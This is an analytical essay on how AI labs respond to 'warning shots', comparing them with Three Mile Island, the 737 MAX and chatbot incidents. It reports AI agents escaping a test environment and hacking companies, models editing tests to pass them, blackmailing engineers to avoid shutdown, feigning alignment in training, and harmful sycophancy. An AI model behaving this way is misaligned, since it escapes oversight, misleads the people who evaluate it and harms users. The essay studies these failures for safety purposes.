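# Would AI labs answer a warning shot with narrow patches or real change?

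## What a warning shot is, and how people expect labs to respond

In AI safety, a warning shot is a serious failure of an AI system that falls short of catastrophe but gives evidence of a larger danger. For most writers on the subject, that danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Misalignment may do little harm in a weak model, but it could do irreversible harm in one capable enough to resist correction. The hope is that people would see misalignment in a weaker model early enough to change course.

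The developers are best placed to change course. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, and writers on AI safety usually call these companies "labs". In July 2026, OpenAI had a failure of this kind. Hundreds of its agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of their test environment, organised themselves, and hacked both the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. Luisa Rodriguez says in her introduction to a podcast episode on the incident that none of the agents tried to tell a human.

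A lab can answer such a failure with a narrow patch, meaning a repair that stops the observed failure and leaves its cause, and the way the company makes decisions, as they were. Or it can make a real change, which reaches the cause, changes who can stop the work, and lasts when it costs time or money. Many responses will fall somewhere in between. Three questions help to place them:

1. Does the response reach the cause, so that a different-looking failure of the same kind becomes less likely?
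2. Does it change who can stop a training run or a release?
3. Does it last once it costs time or revenue?

The question about cause matters because of how companies train models. Part of the training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which people or software score the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model can learn to get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might learn to pass programming tests by editing them. The company can stop that trick by forbidding edits to the test files. But if other tricks still earn high scores, the model may learn to copy the expected answers from somewhere else. To fix the cause, the company would have to change the tasks or the scoring so that tricks no longer earned high scores.

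Who has the authority to stop work is a separate question. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities that require particular safeguards or a pause. A pause can halt a training run, a round of testing or a release, and it can last a day or a year, so the term is vague unless someone specifies what stopped and for how long. If the executives who want a launch can also waive the framework, they still hold the power to stop work. That power shifts only when a safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator can stop work without being overruled.

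The weeks just after an incident are poor evidence of whether a response will last, because attention is high and restraint is easy. Better evidence comes later, when a rival releases a stronger model or a safeguard starts to drive customers away.

### Why a patch is the easier choice

People who expect labs to patch and carry on point first to how much easier a patch is. A developer can block an escape route, rewrite the model's instructions or add some training examples fairly quickly, and keep the product. Looking for the cause takes longer and may fail. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with spaceflight. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable source to wiring with worn insulation near a leaky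 coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do so because they understood every component. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can do the same for a large AI model, because developers grow its abilities through training instead of designing them part by part. Labs therefore retrain the model until the bad behaviour is rare. This is somewhat too bleak, since researchers can sometimes trace misbehaviour to particular training data even when they cannot find it inside the model, though doing so still takes longer than a patch.

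Suppose a lab's managers want to halt training until they understand the fault, but their rivals keep going. Customers and investors can move to whichever company has the best model, and the managers may reasonably doubt that the world is safer with a less careful company in the lead. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that countries face the same pressure, since a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. A repair that lets work continue means the managers don't have to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals.

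The developer also judges whether the repair has worked. It holds the model, the logs and the tests, and its staff benefit if the repair is judged a success. This conflict of interest can matter even if nobody lies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds", and they expect that experts will therefore never agree on what any single observation means.

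Each step in this argument can fail. A repair may be expensive, rivals may have the same fault and also stop, and a regulator can make the judgment instead of the developer. A failure that brings lawsuits or drives away customers also changes the developer's incentives. So the argument is strongest for failures that outsiders never see or cannot interpret.

### Forecasts that labs will carry on

Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an early account of how repairs could succeed one at a time and still fail as a whole. He argues that goals are easier to achieve when they are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because it searches through a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the measured quantity. When raising the measure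 no longer serves the real aim, people notice, and they improve the measure or add a restriction. Christiano expects this to work for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, people need automated help to find the faults, and developers have to train the helpers on something measurable too. People then keep repairing the problems that some measure detects, while the others accumulate.

His essay then turns to systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well in training because good behaviour is how it gains influence, and a developer who promoted the models that seemed nice would be selecting for the ability to seem nice. Society may not respond until it has had a clear warning shot. Yet if developers do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", the medium-sized failures that might have served as warnings may never happen. A series of competent patches could therefore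 reassure people without making them any safer from the large failure.

Christiano says he does not know how often training will produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for comfort, he says, is that training changes a model in small steps, so the model may settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to behave well. If so, fixing small failures is ordinary engineering, and there is no reason to regret the warning shots it prevents.

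Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that the warnings have already come and hardly anyone responded. They recall that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory settings, and humanity's response was "more or less, a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly because each case came in its least worrying form, as rare behaviour in a contrived scenario where the model was perhaps only playing a role. They doubt that the evidence will become unmistakable while models are still weak enough to be safe. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they argue, would not destroy a tenth of the planet. And when a model tries to escape slightly more competently than the last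 one, it will no longer be news because people will have heard about the earlier attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a disaster could push labs in the wrong direction. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. The labs might say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a model that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model past its safeguards, the labs might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be too cynical.

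Something milder has already happened. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of a cyber operation autonomously. The company itself raised the question of why it should keep building such models, and answered that the abilities that helped the attackers are also crucial for defence. That may well be true, but a developer could say it after almost any misuse of AI, so it gives an outsider little evidence of whether the company has taken the warning seriously. It is also only a reason to continue, while MIRI's scenario requires a stronger one, a reason to speed up.

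### What an event needs to work as a warning

A harmful event is an effective warning only if it comes early enough for people to act on it. It has to make an impression, preferably all at once, since people get used to harms that grow slowly. It also has to surprise them, because an outcome everyone expected gives no one a reason to reconsider. People must believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI caused it. They also have to direct their anger at further AI development, though they could as easily demand more AI for protection. Finally, someone needs to have a workable response ready, with advocates in a position to push it, since governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever is already drafted and looks easy.

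Most of the disasters people imagine fail to meet at least one of the conditions on this list. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States. A similar attack by AI agents would certainly make an impression, but it would surprise few people after years of warnings about cyberattacks, and governments would probably respond by paying for AI-based defence. A pandemic that began with help from AI would be shocking enough, but investigators might never establish AI's role.

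These conditions apply differently inside a lab. The staff have the logs, so they can often tell what the model did, and they can act without a public outcry. Surprise and a plan are more likely to be missing. The staff may have watched weaker versions of the same behaviour for months, and nobody may have agreed before the incident on what has to stop.

Pessimists point to COVID-19 as the precedent. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or virulent to study them. The pandemic then caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and researchers still dispute whether a laboratory accident started it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform and which have brought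 little benefit. As of August 2025, the work continued largely unhindered around the world, although the US government was inclined to stop funding it and the subject had become more political. Governments have also done surprisingly little about protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air, none of which requires knowing where the virus came from.

The response to COVID-19 is fair evidence that millions of deaths can fail to prompt preventive action, but it is weaker evidence about how AI labs would respond. The pandemic tested governments and a scattered research community, and no company had to decide whether to withdraw a profitable product that the public blamed for the deaths.

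### The forecast that a disaster would curtail AI research

"lc", a user of the web forum LessWrong, thinks this difference decides the matter. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) argued that pandemics are natural events, so people can complain only about dull institutional failures when disease kills. An AI disaster would have a culprit, quite possibly a large technology company that politicians and journalists already enjoy attacking. lc prefers to compare it to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, which did not conclusively kill anyone but, on lc's account, led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. lc also points to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the United States created new security agencies, expanded the budgets of existing ones and fought a war in the wrong country. lc predicts a large response but does not expect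 a wise one. In the comments, lc guessed that the company responsible would at a minimum close all its AI research, and that Congress would create a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration.

Rob Bensinger, in the top-rated reply to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, called the title too confident. He wrote that nobody knows what would happen, and that a disaster could bring advanced AI closer as easily as delay it. If a disaster did move civilisation from failing at the problem to handling it, he would expect the reason to be that civilisation was already close. Another commenter, burmesetheater, questioned the nuclear precedent because regulation fell on civilian power while military programmes largely escaped it. The commenter suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the labs carried on.

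A commenter called Bucky agreed with lc that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones more likely. Of the replies, this one is the most relevant to warning shots, because lc was writing about deaths in the millions and a warning shot is by definition smaller. Three Mile Island partly answers Bucky, since by lc's account an accident with no certain victims was enough to bring strong regulation. If that account is right, a visible failure with an obvious culprit may matter more than the number of dead.

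The two camps also disagree less than their titles suggest. In lc's account, all the pressure on the company comes from voters, journalists and legislators, which gives no reason to think a lab would halt voluntarily. The incentive argument is about what a lab does while it still controls the decision. Labs could patch failures that stay inside the company, then lose control of the decision after one that spreads beyond it. Yudkowsky and Soares even share the September 11 example. They note that some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the attacks to do it. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government had prepared for one.

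Lab leaders have sometimes said that evidence would persuade them to act, too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much stronger action on AI may become justified if there is better evidence of concrete, imminent danger and we know enough about the danger to write rules for it. A warning shot could supply some of that evidence, unless the company's own repairs have obscured it.

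### How a patch can hide a fault

When developers train a bad behaviour out of a model, they may remove the tendency that produced it, or they may teach the model not to show the behaviour where they check for it.

Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes tests of several common remedies for misalignment learned from bad training data. Evans tried diluting the bad data with good data, training the model further to correct it, and adding prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. Afterwards the models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary testing, but the original fault often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it. In one experiment, Evans mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes, and the resulting model generally behaved well but became misaligned when a prompt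 supplied the right cue. A lab that ran only the usual tests would have found little reason not to release such a model.

Some repairs reach further than others. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this fault in *Teaching Claude Why*. The direct remedy is to train a model on honeypots, which are staged temptations much like those in the test. This improved the test score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had honeypot training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in situations unlike the ones it had trained on.

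For the broader remedy, Anthropic's researchers trained the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, rather than putting the model in the dilemma itself. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this material matched the gain from about 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the model also did better on a separate automated assessment that looked nothing like its training. So when a lab responds to a fault, a better score on the test that exposed it is weak evidence of a cure. A better score on a very different test is stronger evidence but not proof, because an audit covers only the situations its designers thought of.

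A fix that works on one model may also fail on the next. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had read at an earlier stage. So a company that repeats last year's fix on this year's model cannot assume it will work again. Software barriers have a related weakness. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that when a model suddenly finds several surprising ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs it, the developer should expect smarter models to find many more, even after plugging the known holes.

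## Accidents in other industries: Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

In both nuclear power and aviation, a serious accident has followed an earlier event that exposed the same fault, and official investigators have documented who knew about the fault. American nuclear operators first responded to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 by creating an organisation to inspect one another's plants. The initial response to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2018, was the opposite. Pilots received a bulletin, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing revised its software.

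### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Pressure fell, as it does in any leak, but the water level in one tank rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Luckily, the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes they closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

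Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated. In the memo *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) warned Babcock & Wilcox's licensing manager that operators might shut off the emergency water too soon during a leak. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised much the same problem around the same time. None of this reached the companies running similar plants.

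On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core lost its cooling water. Very little radiation escaped. One projection put the expected number of extra cancers at 0.7 among some 2 million people living within 50 miles. But the accident wrecked the reactor and was likely to cost at least $1 billion.

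Other investigators had blamed operator error for the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major one, but it also investigated why. Their training barely covered such accidents, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission also found that people in the industry often raised and studied safety problems without settling them or telling the people who needed to know.

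It therefore asked for changes in organisation and attitudes as well as equipment. "No amount of technical 'fixes' will cure this underlying problem", it wrote, and it worried that unchanged organisations would treat the improvements as business as usual. It also wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners who ran the NRC, but this did not happen, so even the response to Three Mile Island fell short of what the investigators asked for.

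### How nuclear operators inspected one another

In December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other utilities and joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site, and the evaluation included watching the operators handle simulated events.

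INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year it gathered the utilities' chief executives privately and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The utilities jointly owned a company that insured their plants against damage, and it charged less for plants with better INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing this coverage.

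Each operator also had a stake in the others' safety. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, from expanding for more than thirty years. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* gives this shared exposure as the reason utilities have continued to support INPO. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, points to a more direct financial link. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, the operators in effect insure one another.

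INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees were sleeping on the job. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems in 1984, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant, and INPO's inspectors supplied much of the pressure that led it to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

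INPO also stays out of lobbying. The oil spill commission found no such separation in the oil industry, where the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and was the main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet.

### Whether the plants became safer

American plants did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to almost none in 1997, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998). The institute is the industry's trade association, but shutdowns are fairly easy to count. The institute also reports that the rate of workplace accidents fell by nearly 80 percent.

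The plants' output took longer to recover. Their average capacity factor, the electricity they produced as a share of the most they could produce, fell from 64.5 percent in 1978, the year before the accident, to 56.3 percent in 1980, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. By 1985 it had reached only 58.0 percent, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). An earlier edition (2009) gives 66.0 percent for 1990 and 77.4 percent for 1995. Any comparison that starts in 1980 overstates the improvement under INPO, because 1980 was an unusually bad year. Output is also a rough guide to safety, since a plant can raise it by running when it should shut down.

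INPO was one of several changes. The NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) credits the regulator's own reforms, including resident inspectors at every plant and a requirement to report serious events immediately. Ownership changed too. The NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* links deregulation and mergers to a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent companies, although a later replication study raised problems with that result. Most of these sales happened around 2000 or later, so they cannot explain why emergency shutdowns had nearly disappeared by 1997. The effects of INPO and the NRC's reforms are much harder to separate, because both followed the same accident and the two bodies worked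 together.

Even with that uncertainty, this was a real change, judged by the three questions set out earlier. It dealt with the reason the Davis-Besse lesson had not been put to use, it gave people outside the company a way to get a plant closed, and it has lasted more than four decades.

Oversight of nuclear safety may now be weakening. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes NRC plans, directed by the White House, to cut inspections and put more staff on licensing. Ho Nieh of the NRC has defended the cuts by saying that the industry's own safety culture is very strong, which turns the success of self-policing into an argument for less government oversight. But several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO, the industry's self-policing body, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

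### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), followed with an emergency order. Both reminded pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the motor that moves the nose, but neither mentioned MCAS, which many pilots had never heard of. Boeing began revising the software while airlines kept flying the aircraft.

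In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life, or roughly one every two or three years. It still let the aircraft fly because it expected pilots who had read the warning to cope until the new software arrived. On that assumption, the risk of waiting a few months looked low because the fleet was still small.

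But the plan relied on pilots reacting quickly, and Boeing had evidence that they might not. A House of Representatives committee later found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond in four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the findings. Boeing was not required to share the result and did not.

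In March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, in the United States for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

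The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so it was less neutral than an accident investigator's would be. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The FAA had the legal power to stop the aircraft all along, but Boeing could influence how it used that power. Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020.

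### What the missing bolts suggest

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout. Seventeen months after the accident, investigators still did not know who had refitted the panel (Michigan Public, 2025).

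This fault had nothing to do with MCAS, and a repair to flight software could not have prevented it, so it is very weak evidence about the MCAS repair but much stronger evidence about the company. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had not actively looked for risks. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems in how the factory handled removed parts.

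Two crashes and a 20-month grounding had therefore led Boeing to fix the software but not the way it looked for danger elsewhere. The blowout then led to sweeping changes among Boeing's executives and in its factories, according to FlightGlobal's *Final NTSB report on Alaska 737 Max 9 blow-out*, and the FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of the company. The FAA has an interest in saying so, and it is too early to know whether the changes will last.

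### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way organisations get used to warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage that the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came home safely, engineers and managers took this as evidence that the seals could stand some damage. They came to accept more of it little by little, without anyone breaking the rules or deciding to take a large risk. The Kemeny Commission had noticed something similar in nuclear power, where after years without harm to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". An AI lab could fall into the same habit if its models keep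 cheating on tests and nothing bad comes of it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The accident with fewer deaths drew the stronger first response. Three Mile Island, which caused no confirmed deaths, led the nuclear industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months. After the Lion Air 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, the first response was a bulletin to pilots.

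Competition may explain part of the difference. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Boeing was competing with Airbus for sales, and a repair seemed only months away. AI companies are much more like Boeing, since they have close rivals and can patch quickly. They also have no shared insurance scheme that would make one lab pay for another's accident.

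Nuclear operators and Boeing also faced regulators with clear legal authority to stop them. The NRC kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut until 1985, and the FAA eventually grounded the 737 MAX. American law gives no agency comparable standing power over the training and release of AI models. Outside investigators had access to the evidence in both cases, and a crashed aircraft or a ruined reactor is impossible to hide. An AI failure may leave only logs on the developer's own computers.

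These differences mostly suggest that AI labs will do less after a warning than the nuclear industry did. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and INPO has managed with 22 members, so a similar body for AI would not have to be large.

### Reporting an incident and learning from it

Two state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, whose requirement starts in January 2027, will give them 72 hours. California's definition covers some near misses as well as injuries. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

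Davis-Besse gives some reason to doubt that faster reports will be enough. The NRC had known about the event there for 18 months when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. The agency collected huge amounts of information about plant operations, but the Kemeny Commission found that it had no systematic way to look for patterns. A state office that receives a few reports from AI companies could end up in the same position, particularly if it lacks people who can read a model's logs. Neither law creates a body like the NTSB, with its own technical staff and a right to examine the evidence. An outside group investigated OpenAI after its 2026 incident, but neither law required the company to cooperate.

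Investigation is not enough either. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated Davis-Besse, but other operators heard nothing. INPO closed that gap by sending useful lessons to every plant without naming the site they came from. Its members also expect it to check that they have corrected the faults it finds. If a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

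The drawback is that INPO keeps its grades secret, because it believes plant staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. A similar arrangement for AI would let labs learn from one another's failures, but outsiders would still have to take a company's word that it had fixed more than the visible fault.

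## Chatbot failures from 2023 to 2025: Bing, GPT-4o and Grok

Outsiders can see chatbot failures more easily than most AI failures, because users encounter them and post them online. Microsoft's Bing threatened users in February 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to a harmful degree in April 2025, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. Each company made changes within days and kept its chatbot running.

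### Bing and "Sydney"

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, codenamed Sydney internally. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or lovesick. It told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had got it to reveal its rules, that he was a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot".

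Microsoft blamed long conversations. Its post *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* said that after 15 or more questions the model could lose track of what it was answering, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. Days later the company limited conversations to five turns (a question and a reply each) and users to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* put the share of conversations with more than 50 messages at about 1 percent, so few people would notice. The limit made the strange behaviour much harder to trigger but did not address why long conversations could bring out threats.

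Some users wanted their long chats back. Within days Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft is already reversing some of the limits*. By June the limit was 30 turns per conversation, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported. That was twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. The company may have improved the model in the meantime, in which case a longer limit was reasonable.

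When it first loosened the limits, Microsoft also defended its decision to test in public, arguing in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats. But it had already tested the chatbot on the public in India. On November 23, 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called him "irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the warning apparently did not reach anyone who acted on it.

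Microsoft may also have run the Indian test without the required approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. If so, the companies had created a board to review releases without giving it the power to stop one.

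A similar failure occurred a year later, in February 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, reported that Microsoft strengthened its filters and blamed users for writing prompts designed to bypass them. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had received a disturbing reply to a question about suicide, said he had done nothing sneaky. The software had changed a good deal in a year, so the fault may not have been the same, but Microsoft responded in much the same way, by blocking the prompts that had caused the embarrassment.

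### How a warning becomes a joke

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses Sydney to argue that people waiting for a warning shot will not recognise one. Since nothing terrible has happened, anyone who wants to can call the event a minor bug. A weak model's first attempts at manipulation will also look clumsy or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill you. The company patches the bug, people make memes about it, and eventually they cite the long list of harmless incidents as evidence that there was never anything to worry about.

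The patches also didn't get rid of Sydney. News stories and screenshots about the chatbot became training data for later models. By 2024 people could bring out a Sydney-like character in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant. Gwern expects other companies' more polite models to contain the same character, but he thinks bringing it out would take so much prompting that everyone would blame the person who did it.

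This argument is persuasive about the public, and it fits how quickly Sydney became a joke. But near misses may sometimes work as warnings. Three Mile Island also had no confirmed deaths, and it changed the nuclear industry, though it destroyed an expensive reactor, while Sydney caused Microsoft some embarrassment.

### OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI has developed Microsoft's defence of public testing further, under the name iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually more capable models, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says this caution made sense if powerful AI would arrive in one jump. It says that if powerful AI arrives gradually, the way to make the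 next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an earlier statement, OpenAI argued that gradual release lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He said OpenAI's new post favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. His complaint is about the burden of proof. Iterative deployment works only if the company takes weak evidence of danger seriously before a release and applies what it learns afterwards to later models. The next month, OpenAI released an update that tested both conditions.

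### The flattering version of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model very sycophantic. It told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised could be dangerous for someone in poor mental health.

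OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each of the model's answers, for example on whether it is correct, safe or helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

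A few days earlier, OpenAI had said more simply in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. This is a small example of what Christiano warned about, since it is much easier to measure whether someone liked an answer than whether it helped them.

OpenAI had some warning before the launch. The model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off. They had no score to support that impression because OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception served mainly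 to track progress. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the good test results and later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a less flattering account. Four employees said the A/B test had shown that people were more likely to come back to the new version every day, a measure the product team cared about. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a missing test is much easier to fix than a habit of overruling the people who notice a problem.

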